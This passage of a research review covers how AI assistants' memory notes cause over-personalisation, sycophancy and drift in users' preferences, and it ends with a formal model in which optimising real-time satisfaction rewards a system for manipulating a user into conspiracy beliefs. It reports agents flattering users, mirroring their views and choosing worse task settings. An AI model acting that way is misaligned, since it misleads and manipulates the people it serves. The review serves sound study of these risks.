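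A note can also apply more broadly than the original remark. Mao and colleagues measured this broadening in the agents' later answers, not in the notes themselves. When the new questions came from a different domain, agents relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs if they had saved it and 17.8% if they had not. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the broadening also happens during storage, when memory systems frequently remove the personal context of a preference and keep it as a general instruction.

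Across all tasks, agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs with a saved note and 35.6% of runs without one. Some of this gap may arise because agents inclined to accept a claim are also inclined to save it. Comparing runs of the same task leaves a gap of 28.4 percentage points, but doesn't fully remove this effect.

An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, is a firmer test. In Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction not to save the claim cut the share of runs with a saved note from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each saved note raises reliance by about 32 percentage points, the drop in saving explains only about half of the drop in reliance. The notes the agents still saved overstated the claim less often, which may explain the rest.

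Some of the benchmark's other results are reassuring. Agents saved passing opinions in only 23% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 7% in OpenClaw, far less often than claims that the user presented as a signed note or a working method, so a single complaint from Mara would usually not be saved. Newer models also do better. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 70.8% of runs, compared with 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But a saved note still affected the newest models from four companies, which relied on the claim in 40.8% of runs with a note and 16.8% without one. The benchmark did not cover the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

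Agents also act on outdated preferences. Xiang and colleagues tested whether a model follows a user's current preference after the user has changed it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the full conversations, it followed the old preference 16% of the time. The rate was 41% with notes from Mem0, a widely used memory system, 49% with notes from LightMem, and 22–25% with notes from five other systems. If Mara's late nights end in April and she says so, the system may keep both the old note and the new one, and the assistant then has to work out which is current.

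### Preferences applied where they don't belong

Even an accurate note can mislead an assistant that applies it to the wrong task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to fall asleep to. The system retrieves the preference because it and the request are both about music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

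Feng and colleagues asked four models to decide whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the answer or determine it. When the preference should have been ignored, the models ignored it 6–38% of the time, compared with 86% for people. The prompt had told the models to judge whether the preference applied. The newest of the four was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions designed to elicit too much personalisation. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26–61%. Part of that fall was inevitable, since a model without notes can't bring them into an unrelated answer. The change in GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual errors is more informative. It fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 44 with Mem0. Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems returned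 notes even when none were relevant to the question.

Better search would solve only part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with three memory systems and found that 61–62% occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

The consequences can be more serious when an agent acts for the user, because people rarely inspect each setting it chooses. Dabas and colleagues gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about the user's private life. In one task, the user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers counted how many of the important settings were worse than those the model chose without memory. Notes that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift worsened 38–83% of these settings, depending on the model,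 compared with 5–12% for equally personal notes that expressed no such trait.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario over four attempts to make the shift as large as possible. Some of the notes also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in notes from other scenarios, without those shared words, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4, so the shared words explained only part of it. Similarly, a note about Mara's dislike of late nights might lead an agent to choose the quickest check on a tax return that she needs to get right.

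### Agreeing with a person and mirroring their views

When a user asks for advice, a misplaced note can make the assistant too agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive support for the user's good opinion of themselves, through flattery or agreement. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. Suppose Mara snapped at a colleague who asked her to stay late. Telling her that she did nothing wrong would be agreement sycophancy. Explaining a proposed overtime law entirely from the viewpoint of someone who resents long hours would be perspective sycophancy, even if the assistant never told her she was right.

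Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent it an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

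Each model answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
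| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Jain and colleagues report the changes as percentages, but these are percentage points, so the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 30% to roughly 75%. In three of the models, a profile distilled from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations did, although the profile can't have contained more information about the student.

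One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the conversations had no such instruction. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Knowledge of the user can't be the whole explanation, since long conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that the problem is avoidable, though this is only one model. Commercial memory systems may also write better profiles than the simple method in this experiment.

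To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. The conversations alone made no significant difference to the ratings. Explanations moved closer to a student's views, by a quarter to half a point, only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Claude's description of their politics was at least somewhat accurate according to 45% of the students, and GPT's according to 71%. This part of the study did not test memory profiles.

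A model that had described a student's personality more accurately was not significantly more or less likely to take the student's side. So an assistant could become more agreeable with Mara while knowing little about her. But it would have to infer her views correctly to mirror them, so better inference would make mirroring easier.

### Notes compared with the full conversation

Jain and colleagues studied dilemmas in which the user never states a mistaken view. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user does state one and the assistant later reads it in a note. They work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.

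Their benchmark, MIST, contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each scientific question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. For each dilemma, it invented a personal rule that could lead someone to endorse the immoral action. Two copies of a model then played a user and an assistant in a conversation of about eight messages, in which the user expressed the misconception or rule. The model under test answered the original question with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it.

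Bensal and colleagues define the sycophancy rate as a conditional probability:

Sycophancy = P(y = y\* | y⁰ = ŷ)

Here ŷ is the correct answer, y⁰ is the model's answer without context, y\* is the wrong answer that the user's view supports, and y is the model's answer with context. Among the questions that the model gets right without context, the formula gives the share on which it switches to y\* with context. If a model gets 180 dilemmas right without context and switches to y\* on 18 of them, its rate is 10%.

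| Model, on moral dilemmas | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The largest increase was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. With the same notes, GPT-5.2 was right about only 56% of the dilemmas, where random guessing would get 50%.

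The effect on scientific questions was much smaller. Rates were 5–9% with the full conversation and 6–18% with notes, and MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with notes from MemOS than with the conversation. For GPT-5.2 on these questions, Bensal and colleagues report more switches to the user's wrong answer than switches away from the right answer, which is impossible under their definitions. The moral results don't have this problem. The moral effect may be larger because a note about a user's moral rule looks like guidance on how to answer, while a false belief about chemistry looks like a mistake.

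The researchers also tested conversations in which the assistant argued against the user instead of supporting them. GPT-5.2's later sycophancy on the dilemmas then fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Mem0 extracts notes mainly from what the user says, so they mostly left out the assistant's objections. When the user accepted the assistant's correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. If Mara had replied, "No, I care about my career, I'm just tired," the note would probably have included her correction.

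It would help much less if she waited. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with Hermes-Agent, when users took back a claim in conversation after the agent had written its notes, the agent's reliance on the claim fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note brought it down to 30.3%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a correction works best before the system writes the note.

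Notes can also improve answers. They led GPT-5.2 to the correct answer in 72–87% of dilemmas where the user in the conversation had been right and the model wrong, depending on the version of the test. But the model follows mistaken notes about as readily.

Bensal and colleagues propose two remedies, which they tested with Mem0 and GPT-5.2. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction cut the rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a summary of the conversation that recorded who said what cut it to 12.8%. Both remedies did slightly better than the original system on a separate test of factual recall. Warning the model that notes might contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5% but slightly weakened recall. All three rates were higher than the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 achieved with the full conversation.

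To make Mem0 keep the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's. A system that did this with Mara's conversation could store the assistant's remark about her career as if she had said it. The summary avoids that error, but the researchers' version could not update an old summary when new information arrived.

Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to information lost in extraction. They tested summaries of widely different lengths and found no significant relationship between length and sycophancy, so what a note leaves out seems to matter more than how short it is.

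### Zep's objection

Zep disputes this account of memory in *Sycophancy is a design choice*, which mostly answers an earlier version of the study, though its main objections also apply to the later one. According to Zep, the test prompt told the model to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". The memory companies had written that instruction for recall tests, where the notes contain the right answer. On a moral question, a model that obeys it will repeat the user's mistaken view, so Zep argues that much of the measured sycophancy is the model following instructions. The model had no such instruction when it read the full conversation.

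Zep also blames Mem0's design. Mem0's standard instructions tell the extracting model to ignore the assistant's messages, which removes any correction the assistant made. Zep says its own product stores both sides of a conversation, links each fact to the exchange it came from, and records when a fact stopped being true.

Bensal and colleagues varied the prompt separately from the material the model read, and measured sycophancy on the moral dilemmas.

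| What the model read | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The memory prompt raised the sycophancy rate even when the model had the full conversation. But with the same minimal prompt, notes produced more than twice as much sycophancy as the full conversation did. Zep accepts in its post that the content of the notes has more effect than their presentation. Its product also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 1.6% to 15.9%, even though the product keeps the assistant's side of the conversation.

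Zep also objects that the test replaced the conversation with notes, while real products supply notes alongside the current conversation. This is a fair criticism of the test as a model of a long chat. It is weaker when Mara opens a new chat seven months later, because the assistant then has only the note and her question about the promotion, unless the system also retrieves the original exchange.

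Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Zep sells memory systems, and Writer, whose researchers conclude that some users would be better off without them, sells other AI products. The two companies still agree that a memory system should keep both sides of a conversation, and Writer's data support this.

### Is it the profile or personal context in general?

Neither experiment shows whether a model becomes more agreeable because it has information about this particular user or because it has been reading about someone's life. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, separated these two explanations in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to lead a model to agree with a particular invented person, and varied what the model read before each message.

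They counted only inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction or doubt. This restriction is useful because an assistant isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with Mara that twelve hours a week is a lot of time. The table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement across 14 models, compared with when they read the message alone.

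| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person who wrote it | +7.0 points |
| Profile of someone else | little change |
| Long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 points |
| The writer's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
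| The writer's profile, then the writer's own long conversation | +3.5 points |

The matching profile had the largest effect and raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The other person's profile had the same form, so simply having a profile can't explain the increase. Personal conversation had a smaller effect of its own, even when it came from a different person.

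The average increase is far smaller than the rises of 16 to 45 points that Jain and colleagues found in three models. Their profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and their dilemmas always put the user in the wrong, which may explain some of the difference. They also found that unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable, whereas the technical conversation in the Meta experiment slightly reduced agreement on average. The effect of unrelated text therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

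The Meta result is also limited because the researchers wrote each message for a particular invented person, so a matching profile might make a doubtful claim look more credible, for example by showing that the person has relevant experience. The model's wrong answer may then come from overestimating the person's credibility rather than from a tendency to please, and the two causes might need different remedies.

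How the person asked affected agreement more than the profile did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any personal context, 34% of answers to people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement agreed inappropriately, compared with 14% for people who seemed open to it. If Mara asks, "I'm right not to bother with this promotion, aren't I?", she is already inviting agreement. The note about her free time then appears directly above her question, where a matching profile had its largest effect. It gives the assistant another reason to agree, one that came partly from the assistant's own earlier reply.

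## How users' preferences move, and how the loop closes

Suppose Mara accepts the assistant's agreement and doesn't apply for the promotion. Six months later she tells it that free time matters more to her than it used to, which matches the note it has had all along. The note may have been right from the start, her life may have changed, or the assistant may have talked her into it.

### Four reasons an answer can change

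Suppose the assistant asks Mara twice a year how she weighs free time against pay, on a scale from 0 (only pay matters) to 100 (only free time matters). She says 55 in January and 63 in July. Four things could explain the rise.

| Explanation | Mara's case | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Nothing has changed, but she never gives exactly the same answer twice | Ask again after a short gap, with no relevant conversation in between |
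| Change of context | In January she pictured an ordinary week, and in July a week of school holidays | Describe the same situation each time, or ask again when the old circumstances return |
| Life and learning | Her father has moved in, or she has tried free Fridays and loved them | Follow similar people who don't use the assistant over the same months |
| Induced drift | The assistant keeps telling her how much her evenings mean to her | Randomly assign people to different assistants and compare how far they move |

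Noise alone could easily produce a change of eight points. If the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of 6, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5. With the same noise, the average change across 400 users has a standard error of only about 0.4, so a developer could detect an average shift of two points without knowing whether any one user had moved.

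Researchers measure how noisy people's answers are by asking them the same thing twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which predicts how people want an assistant to use its memories of them, includes a test–retest study. It calls the study an initial assessment of consistency that does not capture longer-term change.

A memory system can also try to separate context from lasting preferences. *HabitusMem* (2026) divides what a user wants into durable dispositions, current circumstances and explicit constraints, and stores the evidence for each claim. An agent can then distinguish a disposition that Mara has stated many times from one it inferred from a single choice. The system also distinguishes a preference that a newer one has replaced from one that the user has asked it to stop using but may still hold. But a language model writes these records, so it could still record a temporary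 circumstance, such as a bad July, as a durable disposition.

Learning and induced drift overlap, because "induced drift" means only that the assistant caused a change in the user's preferences. If Mara values her time more because the assistant counted up job B's extra free days, that is induced drift, and she has also learned something.

Random assignment can estimate the assistant's share of the change. Suppose people whose assistant reads notes about them move from 55 to 63 on average, while people whose assistant has no notes move from 55 to 60. School holidays and sick parents affect both groups alike, so the notes account for three of the eight points. Researchers would need a third group that uses no assistant to find out how much of the other five comes from using one at all. They would also have to ask again some weeks after people stop using the assistant, because a shift that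 fades in a day matters much less than one that lasts. Even then, nobody could say how much of Mara's rise came from her notes.

### Seeing a guess about oneself

Recommender systems were showing people predictions of their tastes long before chatbots had memory. In experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that users shown a prediction while rating an item tended to rate towards it, whether or not it was accurate. Users could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* adds that they lost trust in a dishonest system over time.

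In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them, and found that showing them a predicted rating pulled their ratings towards it. These viewers had little reason to use the prediction as a reminder, as someone rating a film they saw years ago reasonably might. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just reacting to a number. It was also linear over the range tested, so even small errors in the displayed rating had small effects.

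A changed rating does not prove a changed preference, since people may report a different number while liking the programme just as much. Later work gives some support to both explanations. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, though no display removed the bias. Part of the bias, but not all of it, arose because the recommendation and the answer used compatible scales, which points to a reporting effect. A talk summarised in ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* reports that recommendations also shifted how much people were willing to pay. If Mara's assistant shows her a score of 70 out of 100 for free time and then asks for her own score, her answer will probably be too close to 70.

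People can be just as open to a false account of what they have already chosen. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants caught only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Their group later had people choose again between the same faces and found that the swaps made them more likely to pick the face they had first rejected.

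In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was much larger among those who had given arguments for them. So if an assistant has wrongly noted that Mara puts time ahead of money, and checks the note by asking her to explain why she does, it might move her preferences towards the mistake.

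The comparison is limited because the experimenters deliberately deceived people, and because most people have thought more about their own working hours than about a stranger's face. Still, some of the returning PRISM participants who endorsed their old descriptions might also have endorsed altered ones.

### Whom people turn to after using an AI

The best-studied shift with assistants is in whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a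 person.

The gap shows that the conversation affected people's preferences, mostly by shifting them towards humans. Based on the number of participants in each group, about 68% of those who talked to the AI had preferred it beforehand, so their preference hardly changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share who preferred the AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This may be because they found the stranger they talked to much less judgmental than they had expected. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the question changed slightly, but it shows why we can't tell which group changed from the difference between them alone.

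The longer study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, is closer to ordinary use. For 28 days, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, they answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

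| Topic of the daily conversation | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

As the last row shows, a month of daily ChatGPT use did not by itself make people want to confide in an AI, so time and growing familiarity with the product can't easily explain the rise in the other two groups. Only people with personal topics had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

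The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because Shi and colleagues excluded those who had missed tasks or used the chatbot too little. The groups' initial preferences also differed more than random assignment would usually produce, possibly because of who remained. The researchers adjusted for these initial preferences. If the starting gap was partly noise, it should have narrowed by the end of the month, but it more than doubled.

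People whose conversations contained more empathy and validation from ChatGPT were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards, but the amount of empathy and validation was not randomised. Someone who already enjoys confiding in ChatGPT will tell it more, which gives it more opportunities to respond with empathy. Adjusting for a yes-or-no answer at the start can't fully remove that difference between people.

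These shifts may reflect what people learned about AI rather than a change in what they value. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI rated its emotional support much higher afterwards, including those who had wanted a human. Someone can weigh comfort and privacy as before and still switch to an AI after finding that it offers more comfort than expected. Both studies relied on what people said they would do, and neither recorded whether participants called their friends less often.

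The five-day relationship trial by Akbulut and colleagues found changes in the same direction. Participants became more likely to say that seeking friendship from a chatbot or sharing intimate information with one is acceptable. Personalisation did not increase either change, and it had no effect on people's confidence in their own abilities. Both personalised groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from a chatbot than the control group was. Since all participants talked to an AI, the trial can't show how much attitudes would have changed without one.

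### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice can also change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people, which compared replies that endorsed what someone had done in a conflict with replies that disapproved of it. In two, people imagined themselves as someone a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight exchanges about a real conflict from their past.

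In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.53 to 2.04 points for being in the right and 1.03 to 1.45 points for willingness to repair the relationship, as one would expect if people hold firmer views about their own lives than about an invented situation. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

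Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed these judgments. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. Similarly, displayed ratings had more influence when people thought the system was reliable. Mara may therefore be more easily swayed by an assistant if she believes it knows her well and has no stake in her decision.

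Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so their experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They had found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral model by adding a step that removed validating language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model. These questions differ from asking who was right, but the result suggests that criticism caused part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

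Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about topics such as relationships, career decisions and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise or had already done it. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70).

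Most of the other outcomes did not change. After three weeks of agreement on questionable decisions, the sycophantic group did not differ significantly from the neutral group in certainty about their views, intellectual humility, how understood they felt by other people, whether they rated themselves above the average person, or how much time they spent with others.

The result on seeking advice may also have a milder explanation. Each week, people rated how inclined they were to consult the particular chatbot they had been using. If one group's chatbot was more pleasant to talk to, that group could prefer it more strongly without any change in what they want from an adviser. Lower satisfaction with other people is harder to explain this way, though the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. The chatbots also kept no memory between conversations, so the trial didn't test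 how notes would have changed the effect.

### The loop in numbers

A simple model shows how small effects could add up. It is illustrative, and no experiment has measured its numbers for any assistant. Let x be where Mara stands on the 100-point scale, and let r be the position that the assistant's reply implies. After each conversation, she moves a tenth of the way towards the reply:

x′ = x + 0.1 · (r − x)

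She starts at 55. If the assistant mirrors her accurately, r equals x and she never moves. If it instead exaggerates her distance from the midpoint by a fifth, its first reply is at 56 and she moves to 55.1, a change too small for either of them to notice. But the next reply exaggerates her new position, so her distance from 50 grows by 2% with every conversation. After 50 conversations, the original 5 points have become 5 × 1.02⁵⁰, or about 13.5, which puts her at 63.5. Someone who started at 45 would end at 36.5, so two people who began 10 points apart would be 27 apart.

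A false memory moves her faster, because it starts away from her actual position. Suppose she is at 55, but an old note puts her at 70 and the assistant always replies from there. The 15-point gap shrinks by a tenth with each conversation, so after ten she is at about 65. If the assistant then asks her to rate herself again, her answer will probably be not far from 70. With the noise assumed earlier, she was originally two and a half standard deviations from the note and is now less than one away. The new rating seems to confirm the note, even though the note was wrong when the assistant wrote it.

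| How the assistant replies | After 10 conversations | After 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors her accurately | 55 | 55 |
| Exaggerates her distance from 50 by a fifth | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Understates her distance from 50 by a fifth | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| Replies from a false memory of 70 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| Replies from a false memory of 70, but moves the memory a tenth of the way towards her each time | 61.7 | 62.5 |

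The third row applies to an assistant that tries to be balanced by moderating everyone's views, which would gradually draw them all towards the middle. In the last row, the assistant keeps correcting its memory until it is accurate, but Mara moves too in the meantime. They meet halfway, at 62.5, and nothing in the record shows that she covered half the distance. If the memory moved three times as fast as she does, they would meet at 58.75.

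The model's most doubtful assumption is that nothing pulls Mara back, since her evenings at home, her bills and her friends' opinions also affect what she wants. Suppose she moves towards each reply but also returns a tenth of the way to 55 each time. Exaggeration then takes her no further than 56.25, and a fixed false memory no further than 62.5. How far assistants can move people therefore depends largely on whether stable preferences underlie their answers, as Plott argued.

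A little evidence bears on the model's shape. Adomavicius and colleagues found a linear effect, which supports the assumption that a reply's pull is proportional to its distance from the person, at least for ratings. In the three-week trial, the shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a pull that soon reaches a limit than steady compounding. But a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations can't build on what it said before.

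Even users who are not gullible can drift. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a model by Chandra and colleagues in which an idealised user, who has no emotions or social needs and updates on each new piece of information, may still gradually come to believe something false. Yao also argues that the loop can close within a single long conversation. Each reply adds the assistant's guesses about the user to the text on which it bases later guesses, so the user's latest message constrains it less and less. In Yao's example, an exhausted worker keeps refusing to write a report, and the assistant takes his continuing to talk as a sign that he wants to finish it. The argument is plausible, but Yao supports it with this invented example rather than with data.

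### Which links researchers have measured

The assistant writes a note based on what a person says, and the note changes its replies. Those replies change the person's preferences, and the loop closes when the assistant bases its next note on what the person now says.

Researchers have measured the first two links directly. Mao and colleagues found that agents recorded passing claims as stable facts or preferences, and several teams found that notes made replies more agreeable. For the third link, the experiments on sycophantic advice and emotional support show effects on people's judgments and their choice of confidant, but none tested a tradeoff such as pay against free time.

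The evidence for the fourth link comes mainly from recommender systems. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes how recommendations can distort users' ratings, and how the system's later recommendations get worse when it learns from those ratings. An assistant that learns from Mara's later remarks faces the same risk, but how far it would be misled depends on whether it accounts for its own influence on what she says.

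None of these studies followed all four links in the same people. The closest to a complete loop is work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, cited by Cheng and colleagues, in which an algorithm learned a slight bias from one group's judgments and amplified it, and other people who then used the algorithm became more biased. Those judgments were about matters such as whether a set of faces looked happy or sad. The relationship trial by Akbulut and colleagues had real notes, repeated conversations and random assignment, but its main results do not show whether people became more like their descriptions in the notes.

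To test this directly, researchers could first ask several hundred people about their tradeoffs in a survey the assistant never sees. They would then shift each person's note slightly up or down at random, let the assistant update it over some months of use, and repeat the survey at the end and again after a break. If the notes only record preferences, people with raised notes and people with lowered notes should give similar answers on average. If the notes also shape preferences, the group with raised notes should give higher answers, and the researchers could check whether the difference appeared in the assistant's records as a mistake or as growing accuracy. Participants would have to agree beforehand that some of what the assistant remembered about them might be wrong.

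## Why optimising for satisfaction can reward changing the person

An assistant with a mistaken note about Mara can accidentally influence her to match it. Training can also reward such influence. If a developer rewards an assistant for keeping Mara satisfied, the assistant can get more reward by giving her more of what she wants, or by getting her to want things that are easier to provide. Mara is easier to satisfy if she has stopped caring about promotion than if she wants help with an application that may fail.

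### A model in which the person can change

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It modifies the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model scores everything that happens with a single reward function, but the paper lets the person's reward function change, including as a result of the assistant's actions.

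At each step, the world outside the person is in some state, s. The person is in a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the assistant's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action, a. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state of the world, s′, and next cognitive state, θ′:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

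Because the rule depends on a, the assistant can affect what the person will want next. The last element is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state:

Rθ(s, a, s′)

This is the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to an action and its result. People in one state can also score events that would happen to them in another. For example, Mara can say today that she would hate to be talked out of her ambitions, even if she would be content afterwards.

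The assistant follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. To say which policy is best, the designer first has to decide which version of the person scores each step, because the model doesn't specify it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If the system shows him the content once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the next time it does nothing, he returns to his old self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions very differently.

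| Who is judging | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U = Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The sum is over all steps, and θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at step t. The first showing adds −100 to the sum because Bob judges it as he is now. Each later showing adds 100 because Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by then and judges it as one.

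| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows the content | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

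Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change in the person. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. The size of the initial loss of reward doesn't matter, because it happens only once.

The scores would show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if both versions of him use the same scale and satisfaction at different times can be added up. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Influencing the person is harder to defend in another of the paper's examples. In one cognitive state, the person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the other, they give 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but the second gives higher scores for everything. Over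 ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 185. The system overrides a wish that both versions share because influence moves the person into the state with higher scores.

### Locking in what someone wanted at the start

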